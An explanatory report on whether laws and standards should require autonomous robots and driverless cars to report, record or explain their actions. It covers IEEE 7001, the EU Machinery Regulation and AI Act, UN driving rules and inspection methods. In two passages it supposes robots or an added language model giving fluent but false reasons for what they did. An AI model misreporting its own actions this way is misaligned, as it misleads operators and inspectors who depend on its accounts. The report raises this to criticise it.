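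The day before the San Francisco floods, news broke that the DMV had ordered Waymo off California's freeways as an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the stoppage to encounters with construction zones. Waymo cars had entered closed freeway lanes in at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) adds that the company updated its software on 6 November, and that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that another car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police weave slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic.

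During the power cut, cars had sent queries about junctions they could mostly handle, but on the freeways they kept driving without sending one when they needed help. Making them send queries more readily might not have prevented this, because software that does not recognise a closed lane will not send a query about it. The warning would have to come from outside the car, for example from a road agency that sends every closure to the fleet before workers set out the cones.

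## What standards and laws require: to report, to record or to give reasons

San Francisco's mayor responded to Waymo's gridlock by asking for statewide standards. Such standards can require a robot to report to its supervisor what is happening, record data for somebody to read later, or give its reasons. Existing standards and laws contain many requirements to report and record but few to give reasons, and those few have large gaps.

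### A standard that includes "why?" and "what if?"

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), covers the transparency of all autonomous systems, from driverless cars to medical software. It came out on 4 March 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022).

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines transparency as passing on information that is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and meaningful to the person who receives it. The draft has a separate scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The published standard also has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous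 Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The table shows what the draft requires of robots for two of the groups.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation of that behaviour | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
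| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each investigator level includes the ones below it. The user levels are independent, so a robot can reach level 3 without offering a simulation. The nuclear rover's dry run would be one way to reach level 4.

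Suppose the maker of the inspection robot in the chemical plant's basement scores it on all five scales.

| Group | What the robot offers | Score | What it would need next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual and a button that explains the last route change | 1 and 3 | A simulation (2) or "what if" answers (4) |
| General public | Lights and sounds that show what it is doing | 1 | Information about the data it collects |
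| Certifiers | A description of the robot and how the maker validated it | 2 | A high-level simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | Video, and a log of readings, commands, decisions and reasons in the maker's own format | 2 | A standard log format |
| Lawyers | Certified quality management | 1 | An ethical risk assessment |

The investigators' score is surprisingly low, given that the log already contains reasons, which belong to level 4. The log misses level 3 because that level requires a standard format. No such standard existed for robots in general when Winfield and colleagues wrote, so the maker could not have scored higher.

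The score a robot needs depends on the risk. In a worked example, Winfield and colleagues decide that a hospital vacuum cleaner needs neither a "why" function nor a log of reasons, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. Omitting them would be harder to defend for an inspection robot that chooses its own routes past contractors. The standard is useful here because it prompts makers to justify the levels they leave out.

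A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want companies to publish all the scores. But an assessor checks whether a feature is present, so a button that returns a fluent, false reason might pass, even though the definition requires honesty. The user levels in the table also don't include a live status report, so a robot could reach level 4 without ever alerting its operator to a change of route.

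### What an ethical black box would store

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots, in 2017. It would continuously store what the robot sensed, the commands it sent to its motors, and relevant data about its internal state. The investigator levels show what such a recorder could contain. For the turn in the basement, the entries might be:

| Time | Entry | Investigator level |
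|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10.2 | Scanner: object in corridor, 3.1 m ahead, gap 0.4 m | 2 |
| 14:02:10.4 | Decision: take side passage | 3 |
| 14:02:10.4 | Reason: gap is below minimum of 0.7 m | 4 |
| 14:02:10.6 | Motors: slow to 0.3 m/s, turn left | 2 |

Reasons take up very little space compared with video. If a robot makes 100 decisions an hour and stores 500 bytes about each, including the reason, it fills 0.1 gigabytes over 2,000 working hours. Video at 5 megabits per second fills 2.25 gigabytes an hour, or 4.5 terabytes over the same period.

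Reasons are harder to obtain because, as Winfield and colleagues point out, the recorder would need access to internal processes that the control system's ordinary programming interface does not normally expose. People drafting the standard also disagreed about whether a robot should interpret its own data, since its interpretation could introduce errors. The risk of such errors is a good argument for keeping the raw readings next to the reason, as in the nuclear rover's design.

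### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding on manufacturers. It will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe.

The regulation has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. "Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor receive information and alerts remotely. Through it, she can also stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, but only when she can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory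 function is inactive.

The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require her to intervene. In the basement, the alert "Unexpected object in corridor. Please intervene" would probably satisfy these duties to report, although she would not know whether the robot had detected a leaking drum or its scanner was failing.

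The regulation mentions reasons elsewhere, in an ergonomic principle that a machine should communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". This is the closest that any of these laws comes to requiring a robot to explain its actions, but it applies only where relevant, and only to machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. A robot that learns is the obvious example, but one with fixed, hand-written plans seems to fall outside the rule, even though its reasons would be much easier to extract. The principle also covers only planned actions, so it would not require a robot to explain last night's detour. It refers to "operators", while the rules on remote surveillance refer to a "supervisor", so it is debatable whether a supervisor is entitled to reasons at all.

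Other provisions limit how much a robot should tell people. Information must not overload the operator, and designers should avoid monitoring that demands long periods of concentration. A manufacturer whose robot explained every small turn to satisfy the principle about planned actions could breach the provision on overload.

The recording duties are more definite. The machine must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. If it has self-evolving behaviour, it must also record data about the decision-making of its software-based safety systems and keep them for a year. Both records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the regulation. These provisions do not give an injured worker or the plant's own maintainer access to the records, and the data about a decision do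 not necessarily include the reason for it.

Many robots are outside the regulation, which excludes road vehicles, seagoing vessels, means of transport on water and in the air, and machinery for military use. It also excludes machinery for nuclear installations if conforming to the regulation might undermine nuclear safety. So it covers the basement robot, but probably not the underwater vehicle, and perhaps not the nuclear rover.

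### The AI Act, and why most robots are leaving it

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Under Article 13, the systems must be transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to interpret the output and use it properly. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

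None of these articles explicitly requires a robot to give a reason for each action. A supervisor may need reasons to interpret a robot's output, but a manufacturer could argue that good training and a clear display are enough. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, such as the rejection of a job application, but it would rarely apply to a robot's choice of route.

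Pavlidis (2024), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, considers explainability one of the principles behind the Act, but notes that the exact techniques and requirements are not yet settled. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, compared the Act with data protection, product safety, liability and company law. They concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that current methods fall short, especially in correctness. An explanation that satisfies one law could therefore fail to satisfy another.

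The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. Its text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law postponed the duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

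For robots, the larger change is that the law moved machinery to a different part of the Act's list of products. The articles on logging, transparency and oversight will therefore not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. Instead, the Commission must amend the Machinery Regulation with requirements that reflect those articles, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP reports that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but cautions that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The Commission could also settle whether a supervisor is entitled to reasons for what a robot does.

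The amendments exclude AI from the high-risk category if it serves only purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A planner that only shortens the basement robot's trips might be exempt, but one that keeps the robot away from contractors would not be.

Some robots stay under the AI Act itself. Medical devices and products for explosive atmospheres remain where they were on the list, so the Act's requirements could apply directly to a surgical robot, or to the basement robot if the plant handles flammable gas. Most of the Act never applied directly to driverless cars. Conventus Law's *Impact of the EU's AI Act Proposal on Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the Act would influence them through later vehicle rules.

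### Rules for roads and workplaces

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must have a safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and produce a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle can drive safely. They must also monitor vehicles in service and report on their safety.

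A parallel regulation, No. 185, also covers data recording, and negotiators were still adjusting that part shortly before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The recorded data is expected to help public authorities manage traffic that mixes automated and ordinary cars, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. These summaries mention no duty to give reasons to passengers or remote staff.

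Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists China, the European Union, the UK and the United States among the markets that endorsed the rules. The rules become American law only if the United States adopts them through its own procedures.

American companies have had to report crashes to the road safety regulator NHTSA since 2021, under a standing order. Cruise filed its false report under this order. In 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting a serious crash from one day to five. The company has to describe what happened, but the order does not require the car to explain its actions.

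The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with what went wrong at Cruise. It makes it an offence for companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to withhold safety information or give false safety information. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes rather than to assign blame. The government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

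Workplace robots come under general accident rules. American employers must report a work-related death within 8 hours and a hospital admission within 24 hours. British employers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain dangerous occurrences. If the basement robot crushed a contractor's foot, the plant would have to report the injury, but the authorities would learn why the robot turned into the passage only if somebody looked for the reason.

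| Instrument | Report | Record | Give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 draft (voluntary) | No live status report in the user levels | Readings, commands and decisions | "Why" and "what if" answers for users, and logged reasons for investigators |
| Machinery Regulation | Full view of operation, and alerts when the supervisor must intervene | Interventions and software versions for 5 years, some safety decisions for 1 year | Planned actions "and why", for self-evolving machines where relevant |
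| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Information for interpreting output, and serious incidents to authorities | Automatic logs for at least 6 months | No general duty for a robot's actions |
| UN driving rules | Safety in service, to authorities | Driving data | None in the summaries |
| US and UK accident rules | Crashes and serious injuries, to authorities | Employers' injury records | None for the robot |

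### The case for a duty to give reasons

A law could close these gaps by requiring every autonomous robot to be able to give reasons for its actions. In *Rethinking Explanations through the Law*, Sanchi (2026) makes a similar case for driverless cars in the European Union. He argues that the law should support a transition to explainable driving, and warns that gaps in regulation could leave vehicles opaque, dangerous and unpredictable.

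One argument for a duty to give reasons is that oversight is of little use if the supervisor cannot understand what the robot is doing. The Machinery Regulation gives her a stop button and an alert, but if she cannot tell a real hazard from a failing scanner, she is guessing whether stopping the robot will make things better. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) adds that the problem becomes worse when learned systems are involved in accidents, because opacity then raises legal as well as safety concerns.

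Explanations also help investigators. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, argue that nobody can fully verify a black-box system before it goes into service, so unexpected failures are inevitable and people will need to explain them afterwards. Lawyers need explanations too, and Dennis and Schwammberger's *Explanations for Lawyers* aims to identify which types would help in court.

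Knowing a true cause of an accident does not always help to prevent the next one. Suppose a robot hits a shelf while driving at full speed on a wet floor, and its scanner detected the shelf late. At that speed, either the wet floor or the late detection would have been enough to cause the crash. "I was driving at full speed and skidded on a wet floor" is then a sufficient explanation, because those two facts guarantee the crash. But if the owner only dries the floor, the robot will still hit the shelf because of the late detection.

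*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes this point about failures in general and proposes looking for necessary explanations instead, using a measure called the degree of responsibility. In its usual form, this is

1 ÷ (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before changing this one would prevent the crash. Driving more slowly would have prevented it without any other change, so speed has k = 0 and a responsibility of 1. Drying the floor would have helped only if the scanner had also detected the shelf in time, so the wet floor has k = 1 and a responsibility of ½. The same goes for the late detection. The owner should therefore start with the speed.

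This supports a duty to record more than a duty to give reasons at the time. An investigator can work out the explanation later, but needs all three facts in the log and a way to test them. If the robot had reported only the wet floor and discarded the rest, it would have met a simple duty to explain but led the investigator to the wrong repair.

### The case against it

A duty to give reasons costs a company money that it could spend on making its robot fail less often. The RoboLeader experiments allow a rough comparison of the two options. In the first experiment, better testing would have to eliminate 65 per cent of the wrong proposals to match the benefit of giving a reason, assuming people accepted the remaining wrong proposals at the same rate as before. In the second, eliminating 10 per cent would be enough.

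Better testing also protects people when the operator is asleep or watching another robot, but engineers can't rely on testing alone. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes assuring autonomous systems as an unresolved problem. In one of its cases, a robot arm for catching space debris, the physical hardware exposed gaps in requirements that had seemed to hold in simulation. A company that has reached the limits of its tests may gain more from keeping the operator well informed than from another month of simulation.

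Giving reasons can also do harm. IEEE 7001's drafters worried that explanations might make people over-confident, and experiments with other systems had already found this effect. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) warns that inappropriate transparency can make a system less ethically acceptable, and notes that transparency conflicts with some security concerns. A robot that explained how it avoids restricted areas might help an intruder find them.

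The most serious problem is that a general duty could reward companies for plausible text. Suppose one company complies by redesigning its planner to store the actual cause of each decision, which takes a year and makes some of the robot's reasons look foolish, such as "I ran out of search time". Another adds a language model that writes a sensible sentence about whatever the robot has just done. An inspector who reads only the messages would probably prefer the second robot. The duty would then have made operators less safe and put the more careful company at a disadvantage.

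A duty to make robots explainable would also need to define "explainable". *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* points out that there is no detailed, easily reusable account of what it means for an autonomous system to be explainable. Without a legal definition, companies would choose the meaning that suited them.

### Reasons only where someone has to act

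These objections are much weaker against a narrower duty, which requires a robot to give a reason only to someone who has to act on it. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction for cars. A driver who sometimes has to take over from the car needs transparency at the handover. If the car could handle every traffic situation, transparency might no longer be critical for safety and would mainly serve trust and comfort.

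The law would then start from the decisions that a robot's safety case leaves to people. For the basement robot, the list might include these:

| Decision | What the person needs | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot before it reaches the contractors | The new route | 20 seconds |
| Send it back along the corridor, or not | Why it left the corridor | 2 minutes |
| Let it work tomorrow | The log of faults and recoveries | Overnight |

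Only the second decision calls for a reason at the time, and adding one to the first message could dangerously delay the operator's response.

A manufacturer should be free to avoid the duty by leaving every decision off the list if it can show that the robot is safe without anyone's help. The Machinery Regulation already requires autonomous mobile machinery to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives orders. But a manufacturer that lists no decisions can't blame an accident on the supervisor's failure to intervene. Uber's safety argument in Tempe depended on an operator who received no useful warning, and such a list would have exposed the problem before the car went on the road.

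The narrow duty gives investigators too little information, because they work long after the event and a manufacturer can't predict what they will need. They need a separate duty to record, which should apply even to robots that don't have to explain their actions to anyone at the time. Logging reasons doesn't distract an operator and takes little storage.

The wording would have to allow for very different robots. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), a guide for any field, uses terms such as "appropriate" and "suitable", but calls for users to describe and justify their interpretations. A law could similarly let the manufacturer propose which decisions need reasons and require it to defend the list to a regulator.

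### How an inspector could test compliance

An inspector can begin with the list of decisions and check whether each message contains what the person needs and arrives in time. If an operator has two minutes to decide and the reason takes three to arrive, the robot fails the check even if the reason is accurate.

The form of the explanation also matters. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) uses safety standards to derive a rubric for which explanations are admissible in autonomous driving. As its title suggests, it considers the type of output before its quality. For example, a coloured image showing which pixels influenced a neural network might help an engineer, but it would not help the basement operator decide whether to send the robot back.

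Next, the inspector has to check whether the robot's reasons are true by causing known faults and comparing its answers with the actual causes. The inspector should choose the faults and keep them secret so that the manufacturer cannot prepare the answers. The faults should include some for which the obvious reason is wrong, such as a scanner fault that looks like an obstacle.

If a robot gives the right reason in all of n independent tests, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence. Sixty correct answers would therefore show an error rate below about 5 per cent, and about 300 would show one below 1 per cent. These limits apply only to faults like those in the tests, so a robot that explains blocked corridors perfectly may still give false reasons when its map is out of date.

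Finally, the inspector can test whether the reasons improve operators' decisions more than status reports do, a comparison that would also suit the nuclear rover. If the reasons don't, the manufacturer should have to change the messages or redesign the robot so that its safety no longer depends on those decisions.
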